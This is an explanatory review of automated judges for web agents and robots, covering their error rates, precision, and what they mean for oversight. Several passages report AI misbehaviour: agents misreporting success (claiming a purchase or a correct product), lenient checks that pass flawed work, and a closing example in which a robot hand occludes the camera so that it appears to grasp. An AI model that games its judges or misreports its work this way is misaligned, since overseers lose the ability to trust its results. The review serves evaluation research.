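### When good work does not produce a result

The Universal Verifier's process score is

r = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (points available on applicable criteria)

In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or report that no such flight was available. It earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking the flights and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, so its process score was 10/13, or about 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied, and the score would have been 9/9. When comparing the judge with people, Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a success.

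The outcome verdict is separate from the process score. Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login to add anything to the cart, and the user has not supplied a password. If the agent reports the problem clearly, it can receive full marks for process, but the outcome is still a failure because the user does not have the product.

This separation requires the judge to decide what the agent could have controlled. A login wall or a sold-out product does not reduce the process score, but giving up after one failed attempt does. These cases may be hard to distinguish using screenshots alone, since they do not always show whether the agent had another way to proceed.

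The judge assigns the process score after reviewing the whole recording, and the score covers parts of the task rather than individual clicks. It is therefore a form of step-level feedback, not the approval in foresight that MONA requires.

### How often the judge agrees with people

CUAVerifierBench contains two sets of recordings, both from Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled the 140 recordings in the internal set. External annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 recordings of tasks from Online-Mind2Web. In the table below, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of real successes that the judge rejects.

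| Set and judge | Outcome kappa | Outcome FPR | Outcome FNR | Process kappa | Process FPR | Process FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: WebVoyager's judge | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Internal: WebJudge | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Internal: Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Browserbase: WebVoyager's judge | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
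| Browserbase: WebJudge | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Browserbase: Universal Verifier | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa throughout. But the comparison on process is somewhat unfair to the older judges, because each gives only one verdict and was not designed to score process separately.

Rosset and colleagues describe their judge's false positive rate as near zero. This is fair for the internal set, but on the Browserbase set the judge accepted 8% of the failed outcomes and 20% of the failed processes. It also rejected almost a third of the real successes in both sets, which an overseer would have to allow for when using it to measure an agent's ability.

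The Browserbase figures are probably the better guide to new recordings, because the researchers used the internal set while developing the judge. The internal set is also small. The published error rates imply it contains only 59 failed attempts, so a rate of 0.01 means the judge accepted about one failure or none. A judge that accepted 5% of all failures would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of those 59.

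The older judges ran on older models, which might explain the difference, so Rosset and colleagues gave all three judges the same model, GPT-5.2. On the internal set, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. Its kappa reached 0.43, still well below 0.64. WebJudge also accepted fewer failures, but its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 because it rejected more than half of the successes.

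The researchers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. This seems right for overall agreement, but its low false positive rate also depends on the model. When they ran the verifier on GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of the failures in the internal set, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. A developer who copied the design but used a cheaper model could not expect to match the published error rates.

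### Did the judge correct the annotators or sway them?

Annotators of the Browserbase set first judged each recording without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. They then saw the verdict and the reasons for it, and stated whether they agreed. The comparison in the table above uses the labels from the second step, which the verdict may have influenced.

Outcome kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.39 before they saw the verdict and 0.63 afterwards. The table above has 0.58 because it averages three runs of the judge. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of recordings:

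| | Before annotators saw the verdict | After they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotators accept | 11 | 11 |
| Judge accepts, annotators reject | 4 | 4 |
| Judge rejects, annotators accept | 18 | 6 |
| Judge and annotators reject | 73 | 85 |

The whole improvement comes from about twelve attempts that the judge had rejected and the annotators had at first accepted. Individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (about one in six), 33 of them towards the judge's verdict.

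Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had approved the attempt because the agent had set the right filters, but the judge flagged a cheaper car in the results. In another recording, the agent listed plausible-sounding services at UPS collection points, which the annotator had accepted from general knowledge. The annotator checked again and found that these services did not appear in any of the screenshots.

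The judge may also have swayed annotators when it was wrong. They saw no deliberately mistaken verdicts, so the study can't show how often they would have accepted one. Seeing the judge's reasons also did little to bring the annotators into agreement with each other. They agreed on 79.6% of outcomes before and 82.5% after, but their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa can fall even when agreement rises, because more "failure" labels make agreement by chance more likely.

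One of the paper's main claims is that the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this is true only of the labels that annotators gave after seeing the judge's verdict. Before they saw it, the kappa between two annotators was 0.57, well above the 0.39 between the annotators and the judge.

The choice of labels makes much less difference to the false positives. The judge's false positive rate was 5% against the earlier labels. The labels also can't explain why the older judges did so badly. Even if WebJudge accepted all twelve of the attempts in question, counting them as successes would lower its false positive rate on this set only from 40% to about 31%.

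Annotators agreed less about process than about outcomes. Before they saw the judge's scores, the kappa between them was 0.45 when they gave a plain yes or no on process, and 0.36 when the researchers converted their rubric scores into a yes or no. The 0.8 threshold accounts for some of the disagreement, because scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are almost the same but get opposite labels. The annotators' rubric scores differed by 0.21 on average.

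Judging an agent's process is also more subjective than judging its outcome. Annotators can often tell whether an agent booked the right hotel by looking at the confirmation page, but whether it searched hard enough before giving up depends on how much effort they expect. Reading the judge's reasons did not increase the annotators' agreement on process labels, which was 72.8% both before and after. An automatic judge can hardly be expected to match human process labels when people disagree about them.

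### What an acceptance is worth

The false positive rate alone does not tell a developer a judge's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

precision = s(1 − FNR) / [s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed, which is close to Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on *OSWorld 2.0*. If the error rates from CUAVerifierBench applied to these attempts, the results would be:

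| Judge and source of its error rates | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, internal set | 152 | 360 | 30% |
| WebJudge, internal set | 134 | 176 | 43% |
| Universal Verifier, internal set | 136 | 8 | 94% |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase set | 138 | 64 | 68% |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase set, labels from before annotators saw the verdict | 76 | 40 | 66% |

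A developer who kept the attempts that WebVoyager's judge accepted would keep mostly failures. The Universal Verifier is much better, but it has two false positive rates, 1% and 8%. The collection would be fairly clean at the lower rate, but almost a third of it would be failures at the higher one.

The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If only 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, the Universal Verifier, at its Browserbase error rates, would accept about 14 successes and 78 failures, a precision of 15%. If 600 succeeded, its precision would be 93%. A judge that works well on tasks the agent finds easy may therefore be of little use on tasks the agent can barely do, where developers most want new examples.

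A judge can also report an accurate success rate while getting many individual attempts wrong. With the Browserbase error rates, the Universal Verifier would accept 202 of the 1,000 attempts, close to the true 200, because the 64 failures it accepts offset the 62 successes it rejects. *StructAgent* (2026) gives a real example in which errors partly cancel. Its judge, which follows WebJudge's method with a newer model, misjudged 21 of 150 attempts, but because 7 were false positives and 14 were false negatives, its success rate was only 4.7 percentage points too low. That accuracy may be good enough to rank agents, but someone who wants to know whether a particular purchase went through needs the individual verdict to be right.

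### A wider range of agents and tasks

All the recordings in CUAVerifierBench come from one agent. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,302 recordings of agents built on four models and run on five collections of web tasks. Six experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether the agent had repeated the same steps without making progress.

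None of the twelve judges the researchers tested reached 70% precision. The best, a GPT-4o judge that read a text description of the final page, had 69.8% precision and accepted 83.1% of the real successes. Since about 27% of the attempts in the collection had succeeded, these figures suggest that it accepted roughly 14% of the failures.

Many of the errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without access to the screenshots agreed. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge credited it with buying the cereal.

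More evidence did not always help. A judge using GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% when it also had the text description of the page. The Universal Verifier examines a few screenshots for each criterion, partly to avoid this kind of overload.

The results on side effects are more worrying. Only about 7% of the GPT-4o mini judge's warnings were correct, so an overseer would have to review around 14 flagged recordings to find one real problem. When given the screenshot, the judge also missed two thirds of the side effects that the experts had identified. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but these results show that a judge's accuracy on success is a poor guide to its accuracy on harm.

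Judges quickly got better at telling whether an agent had succeeded. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same recordings, its precision was 82.0%, although it rejected many real successes.

The human labels also contain errors. Two experts labelled the same sample and agreed on 89.3% of the outcomes. Rosset and colleagues had one of their own experts review 30 recordings from the collection that were labelled successes, and the expert considered eight of them failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to find a product whose image was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one with a screenshot from a phone. Some of these disagreements may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Either way, it isn't useful for a judge to match a set of labels much more closely than careful people do.

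### Having an AI agent design the judge

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions to models. One researcher refined it over three weeks and 32 experiments, and its outcome kappa on the internal set rose from near zero to about 0.7. The team then tested whether Claude Code, a programming agent, could do the same work using Claude Opus 4.6.

In one test, the agent received the code and the general design principles but none of the instructions. It could make any change that raised kappa without raising the false positive rate. Another agent checked that it was not copying test examples into the instructions. After about a day, its kappa levelled off at around 0.55.

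The researcher and the agent differed mainly in how they used the judge's failures. The researcher noticed, for instance, that the judge often rejected attempts over trivial points, and added a general rule to separate trivial faults from serious ones. The agent was more likely to adjust a threshold or add wording for a single case. This comparison may overstate what the agent can do by itself, since the agent started with principles that came from the researcher's work.

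In another test, the agent started from the researcher's best version and improved on it. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the rubric score was 95% or higher, that model had to name a specific serious problem before it could reject the attempt. However, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical instructions, so some of the apparent progress may have been luck.

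For oversight, the more basic limit is that both the researcher and the agent needed human labels to tell whether a change had helped. An agent that optimises a judge against 140 labelled recordings will also learn to reproduce any mistakes in those labels.

### Programs make mistakes too

Some tasks come with a program that inspects the final state of the computer, but these programs also make mistakes. In tests by Lù and colleagues, the official programs had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any of the twelve model judges, yet they accepted only 55.9% of the real successes. One program rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of only the park's name. On one collection, such errors led the programs to rank an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL above one built on GPT-4o, while the experts ranked them the other way round.

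In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in newer benchmarks. They built attempts that they knew to be right or wrong, such as a correct solution with one step missing, and ran the official checks from six benchmarks on them. These benchmarks consist mostly of programming, command-line and customer-service tasks, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that work from screenshots.

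| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept an attempt that is slightly wrong; 24 more cannot detect from the database that an agent did nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a part missing |
| MCP-Atlas, which uses a model as judge | 500 | 72 change verdict when given the same input twice; 47 reject a correct answer in different words |
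| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a faulty result |

Most of the faults made the checks too lenient. In one data-processing task, for example, the program compared five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". Different methods may partly explain why this differs from the earlier finding. Zhang and colleagues built many near-misses to look for gaps in the checks, whereas Lù's team used real attempts, which may rarely have come so close to being right.

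Zhang's team also had AI agents write new checking programs before any attempt existed. These programs tended to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those written by the researchers' own system accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. Writing the test in advance prevents it from being tailored to an attempt, as with the Universal Verifier's rubrics, but its author must guess every form a correct solution might take.

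Both projects favor evidence that is harder for the agent to produce just by writing something. The Universal Verifier ranks screenshots above the agent's account, and *Veritas* instructs its programs to rely on the database wherever it can settle the question. In a simulated bank, one generated program accepted that the agent had verified a customer's identity because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the bank's database contained no record of the check.

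For web agents, a judge can sometimes use evidence beyond the screenshots. *WebRetriever* (2026) presents a judge that also reads the requests a page sends while the agent uses it, which can show whether a search filter took effect. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of attempts by three agents on Online-Mind2Web, compared with about 87% for WebJudge. The two judges used different models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra evidence.

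*VeriCUA* gives its judge tools to search for evidence. This takes about ten model calls instead of one, so it suits reviewing finished recordings better than supervising an agent as it works. The judge abstains when a recording contains no evidence about a requirement, so an overseer gets fewer verdicts but knows which attempts a person still needs to check.

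## How reliably can a model judge progress from video?

The judges in the previous section mostly give a verdict on a finished attempt. If a robot failed fifty times to put the red mug on the tray, such a judge could mark every attempt as a failure without indicating which came closest. Developers who train robots therefore often use progress scores, which can rise, stay level while the robot waits, or fall if it drops the mug.

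Progress scores can make training faster. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained some judges to predict success and others to predict progress, then used their scores to train robots on three simulated tasks. The robots learned considerably faster from the progress scores than from the success scores, and almost as fast as from the simulator's true rewards. A scale with five levels worked about as well as a continuous one. More accurate judges tended to produce more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

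However, progress is harder to judge than success. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) points out that similar images can come from different stages of a task. If a robot has to move two identical mugs, picking up the first can look almost the same as picking up the second. A judge needs to know what has already happened, which a few recent frames may not show.

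### Progress and elapsed time

Few recordings come with progress labels, so developers often use time as a substitute. In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. Ten seconds into a 40-second recording, the label would be 0.25. These labels require no human annotation, but they increase even while the robot hovers over the table without making progress. They also don't work for failed attempts, which may end no closer to the goal than they began.

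The most common test of progress scores, value-order correlation, has a similar weakness. It compares the order of a judge's scores with the order of the frames, and it is 1 if the scores rise throughout the video and −1 if they fall throughout. A judge that ignored the images and reported only the elapsed time would get a 1 on every video.

A better test for oversight is whether the judge gives better attempts higher final scores. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing attempts at the same task in pairs:

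τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a successful attempt, 0.4 to a partly successful one and 0.6 to a failure. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3.

A judge can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their judge only to predict progress. On new recordings, its value-order correlation was 0.93, but its τ was 0.31. When they also trained it to compare pairs of videos, including failed attempts, its τ rose to 0.64 while its value-order correlation barely changed, at 0.94, so a test of frame order alone would have missed the improvement.

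### Scores from models without robot training

Generative Value Learning (GVL), a 2024 method, is meant to keep a model from judging progress by the order of the frames. According to *TOPReward*, GVL shuffles the frames of a recording and prompts a general vision-language model to give each one a progress score. The model then has to base its scores on what the frames show.

GVL's results depend heavily on the model it uses. On successful recordings from 33 robot datasets, its value-order correlation was 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0 with Molmo2-8B, both small open models. *TOPReward* suggests that the smaller models may understand the videos well enough but have trouble following the instructions and writing accurate numbers.

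Its own method, as described earlier, uses the model's probability for the word "True" instead. To follow progress over time, the software shows the model longer and longer portions of the recording and calculates

rₜ = log p("True" | the first t frames, the instruction)

On the same datasets, this method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's value-order correlation from 0.22 to 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43, lower than with GVL, possibly because its interface requires a conversation format that interferes with the method.

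To draw a progress curve, the software rescales the values in each recording so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so even an attempt that makes little progress will reach 1 at some point. An overseer comparing attempts has to use the raw values instead.

The raw values do depend on the instruction. Across 150 successful recordings, they averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. Even 19% is low for a task the robot has completed, so a developer would have to choose the threshold for success by experiment.

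In a test with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B and 96.5% of the time with a larger version. Each score combined the change in the model's confidence during the video with its answer to a direct question about whether the robot had succeeded, so the result does not show how well the "True" score works alone. When Liang and colleagues tested that score on their own collection of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, its τ was only 0.13.

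### Training a judge on failures

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them gets little practice in recognising failure. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful recordings by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success when the instruction was changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure when it was changed to cleaning the pot.

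The researchers scored each example from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. A vision-language model checked the new examples and rejected those whose scores did not fit. The researchers also included recordings from RoboArena, a collection of real robot evaluations in which people had scored both successes and failures. They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples.

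The artificial failures made the 4-billion-parameter judge much more accurate. Its average error was 0.85 levels with all the training data, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without the shortened videos and changed instructions. On RoboArena recordings, the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases, so the artificial failures mainly helped with other robots and settings, where the judge had seen no real failures.

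To compare judges, the researchers built RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 recordings with scores that people had checked. If all five levels were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The researchers tested 22 models, including these:

| Judge | Average error, whole test | Average error, RoboArena recordings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
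| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Larger and more specialised models were not always more accurate. GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5, while Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, came only eleventh. The leading general models also did worse on RoboArena than on the test as a whole. This may be because real failures are harder to recognise than artificial ones, but RoboArena also differs in other ways, such as using a single type of robot.

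A judge's average error can differ greatly from its error in a particular setting. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another. Even RoboReward 8B, the most accurate judge overall, had an error of 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot. An overseer with a new robot would need to test a judge on that robot before trusting the judge's scores.

These results are from January 2026, and general models have since improved. *D&A* lists an error of 0.66 for GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and 0.63 with its highest reasoning setting. A developer who can afford such a model may no longer need a specially trained judge, at least for short tasks like those in RoboRewardBench.

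Differences in error that look small can matter in training. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using scores from people or from one of two automatic judges. Each result comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the training scores | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| People | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
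| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Comparing two attempts

It is hard to say how much progress a robot had made 12 seconds into a failed attempt, but much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang and colleagues used such comparisons to train Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that judges progress, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures.

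Robometer learns to do three things at once. It predicts progress at each frame, using time as the label in successful recordings. It also predicts whether the task is complete at each frame, and which of two videos better carries out an instruction. Training minimises the sum of the three errors:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

There are three kinds of video pairs. Some show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the judge has to prefer the one that matches the instruction. The third kind pairs a successful video with a copy in which part of it plays backwards. The judge has to prefer the original and predict falling progress during the reversed part. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the judge can't use length as a clue.

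The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three universities. Its τ is 0.64 in their results table but 0.66 in the text. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean Robometer put 82% of the pairs in the right order. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward judge reached 0.50 and GVL 0.19.

Much of Robometer's advantage seems to come from its data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on the same examples as RoboReward, its τ was 0.55. The new training method therefore added about 0.05, and the larger dataset added another 0.09.

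Robometer also worked better for training a real robot. On a single-stage task, it raised the success rate of a general robot model from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training included mismatched instructions.

### Describing the video before scoring it

*D&A* gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at "unfolding the shirt". A useful score would have fallen as the robot folded the shirt. GPT-5.3 instead wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next and rescaled the changes to between 0 and 1. The moment with the most movement would score 1 even if the robot were only waving its arm in front of the camera.

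The paper attributes this to confirmation bias. The request assumed that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and training on human feedback may make models less likely to challenge a user's assumptions. The paper does not test this explanation directly, but in its other experiments, several judges also gave high scores to failures.

Its solution, Describe and Assess, separates the description of the video from the judgement of success. If o is the video and l is the instruction, the method can be written as

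R(o, l) = A(l, D(o))

D is the describer, which never receives the instruction, and A is the assessor, which never receives the video. Both can be the same vision-language model with different prompts and no shared memory. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A model receives the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. The describer receives the video and this list. It describes the first and last frames, then what happens in each sampled frame. Its prompt tells it not to guess the robot's purpose and warns that the robot may do things that make no sense.
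3. The assessor receives the instruction and the descriptions, and writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete.
4. The assessor compares each description with that success criterion and gives it a percentage for progress. The percentage can fall as well as rise.
5. Software fills in the scores between the sampled frames by drawing straight lines between them.

The describer gets a list of objects because it doesn't know the task and may leave out something important. It might write that the robot moved "a mug", and the assessor could not tell whether it was the red one. A list with a red mug, an orange mug and a red bowl makes the describer distinguish between them without revealing which one the robot should move. But if the table held only a red mug and a tray, the list would make the task fairly easy to guess.

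The assessor's prompt also forbids it from replacing a missing object with a similar one. If none of the required objects appears in the descriptions, every frame must score 0. This rule should prevent the orange mug from passing as the red one if the describer got the colour right, but the assessor can't correct a mistaken description because it has no images.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot had to pour exactly 16 grams of coffee beans but stopped when the scale read 14.8. The final score was 92%, which is a reasonable measure of progress, although the robot had failed. A developer who treated anything above 90% as a success would have accepted the failed attempt. In another example, a robot touched a lamp's switch without turning the lamp on. The score rose to 30%, then fell to 0 when both arms withdrew with the lamp still off.

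### Which parts of the method help

The paper tested the parts of the method separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the recordings on which Liang and colleagues had tested Robometer:

| Version | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.486 |
| With a written success criterion | 0.561 |
| With a criterion and a separate description, but no object list | 0.457 |
| Full method | 0.626 |

The text of *D&A* reports gains of 0.18 from the written criterion and 0.26 from the full method, but the gains calculated from its table are only 0.075 and 0.14. The smaller gains are the ones to use unless the researchers correct the table.

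Without the object list, withholding the instruction from the describer produced worse results than the plain prompt, because the descriptions sometimes omitted important objects. Adding the list raised τ by 0.17. A developer who wanted a simpler method could add only the written criterion, which provided about half of the full gain in a single model call.

### Comparing the judges

The researchers also created a new test, D&A-Bench, with 27 successful and 27 failed recordings of 14 tasks. Many tasks depend on small details, such as building a tower of exactly five blocks or unplugging only the white cable. Each instruction comes in ten wordings.

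The table below combines results from D&A-Bench and RoboRewardBench. The plain prompt, GVL and Describe and Assess all used Gemini 3 Flash, while TOPReward used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The plain prompt's τ is calculated from the difference the paper reports.

| Judge | Order of frames, D&A-Bench | Kendall's τ, D&A-Bench | Average error, RoboRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
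| GVL | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| RoboReward | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Robometer | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Describe and Assess | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The plain prompt did best on frame order, but three judges matched or beat it at telling successes from failures. The test was small, and these differences were within its margin of error. One would expect this pattern from a judge that steadily raises the score as if the robot were succeeding.

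One task in D&A-Bench was to press the Enter key, which caused a brief change on a screen. In the failed attempt, the gripper came close to the key without pressing it, and the final frame looked much like that of the successful attempt. Describe and Assess distinguished the two attempts. The plain prompt, GVL and TOPReward gave both attempts high scores, Robometer gave them nearly the same score, and RoboReward scored the failure as a success.

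D&A-Bench has so few recordings that it is better at exposing judges' weaknesses than at ranking them precisely. Thirteen of its tasks have two successes and two failures, and the fourteenth has one of each, so there are only 53 pairs of a success and a failure at the same task. Teams tend to do best on tests they built. For example, TOPReward had a value-order correlation of 0.94 on its own collection, compared with 0.49 on D&A-Bench.

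### How much a stronger model helps

Describe and Assess requires no training, so a developer can switch to a better model as soon as one is available. On Liang and colleagues' recordings, the method raised the τ of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.28 to 0.41 and that of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.52 to 0.62. With a plain prompt, switching to the newer model added 0.24, about twice as much as the method added to either model.

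GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 with Describe and Assess on these recordings, and 0.79 on D&A-Bench. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.73 on the recordings, but did about as well there with a plain prompt. The researchers suspect that Google trained Argon on the recordings, because Describe and Assess did improve its results on D&A-Bench. The paper includes no confirmation from Google, and Argon may instead need less help with easier videos.

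The paper claims that Describe and Assess with Astra achieves the best results on all three tests. But its error on RoboRewardBench is 0.63, the same to two decimal places as that of GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and the highest reasoning setting.

### Using the descriptions to train robots

In the most striking robot experiment in *D&A*, the instruction was "put the fruit in the bowl". At first, the robot kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of a banana and succeeded 10% of the time. Describe and Assess gave no reward for moving the cone, and after about 90 minutes of training, the robot succeeded every time. TOPReward gave high scores for moving either object, and the robot trained with those scores ended with a 5% success rate.

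Two other experiments used the scores to train robots on recordings of mixed quality. In one, a two-armed robot had to move a book from a shelf to a box. A model trained to imitate all the successful recordings, including clumsy ones, succeeded 20% of the time. The paper reports that using the scores improved this by 80%, which apparently means 80 percentage points. In the other, a robot had to pull a particular book from a shelf. Training on the highest-scoring parts of the recordings reduced the average time of successful attempts from 28.5 to 18.8 seconds.

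The assessor can also explain a failure in words. A planner can use an explanation such as "the robot stopped pouring too early" to decide what to change, which it can't do with a score of 0.92. In a simulated test, a language model wrote programs to control a robot and had up to 25 attempts from each of 500 starting positions. It solved the task from 11.4% of those positions when it had no record of earlier attempts, 40.6% when it knew which attempts had failed, and 51.4% when it also received written feedback.

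The method is probably too slow to supervise a robot while it moves. With four Gemini models, scoring one recording took between 24 and 58 seconds on average and cost between 1.5 and 6 cents. The method can also miss brief events between the sampled frames. If it sampled a 40-second recording only eight times, the frames would be nearly six seconds apart, long enough for a robot to drop a mug and pick it up again.

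### Does the score fall when the robot undoes its work?

A robot may drop a mug and still finish the task, so a judge should recognise both the setback and the recovery. Reversed videos, like those used to train Robometer, are an imperfect substitute for real mistakes. A reversed video of a robot lifting a mug appears to show the robot setting it down carefully, whereas in a real mistake the mug might slip, tip over and roll away.

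*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a dataset that includes real mistakes. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a failed grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, but the robot completes the task in every recording.

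The researchers give each stage a fixed share of the total progress. The target score rises steadily during a stage, falls during a mistake, and then rises faster so that it reaches the right value at the end of the stage. The amount by which it falls per frame is

β = min(α, v/L)

where α is the rate at which it was rising before, v is the progress when the mistake began and L is the length of the mistake in frames. The second term keeps the score from falling below 0.

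Suppose a stage should take progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, so the target rises by 0.0025 per frame. The robot drops a bottle after 60 frames, when the target is 0.40, and the mistake lasts 20 frames. The target falls to 0.35 during the mistake, then rises to 0.50 over the last 20 frames. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work the robot loses. If the bottle had fallen back into its original bin, the robot might have lost all its progress in that stage, but the target would still have fallen only to 0.35. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their targets are only a proxy for setbacks.

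They also trained a new judge, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. An empty gripper above a basket might mean that the robot has not yet picked up the bottle or that it has just put it down. If a judge considered progress of 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely, their average of 0.5 would match neither situation. REMORA instead assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress, finds the most plausible ones and selects the one closest to its previous estimate. This keeps the score steady, but it could delay the response to a sudden loss of progress.

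On the bottle task, REMORA had an average error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.035 for SARM, an earlier progress model trained on the same targets. Using the median of REMORA's predictions instead of selecting a plausible level raised the error to 0.060. SARM was slightly better at putting the frames in order of progress, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. On the parcel task, REMORA had an error of 0.011 and SARM had 0.018, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

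These averages are weak evidence of how either judge responds to mistakes. Even in the bottle recordings, people marked only about 2.4% of frames as errors, so a judge could ignore most setbacks and still have a low average error. The paper shows one example in which REMORA's score falls and recovers as intended, but it gives no separate results for error frames. It also does not test general models such as GPT-6 Astra. A more useful test would measure how often and how quickly a judge's score falls after a mistake, and include attempts that never recover.

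### Model-made tasks and rewards in 3D games

When the agent in *SIMA 2* learns by itself, Gemini suggests tasks that the agent can probably complete from its current position, and adjusts them as the agent plays. The researchers call the Gemini-based scorer a "universal reward function", meaning one that can provide a reward for any task.

They present this as a first step and report that training led to higher scores and improved capabilities. On their own, higher scores from Gemini would be weak evidence of improvement, because the agent might have learned to do things Gemini overrates. The average could also rise if Gemini began suggesting easier tasks. A fairer measure would keep the tasks fixed and have people score the attempts.

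## What happens when an agent is trained against such a judge?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In one task from OpenAI's account of the work, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked to the human viewer as if it were grasping the object. The developers added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

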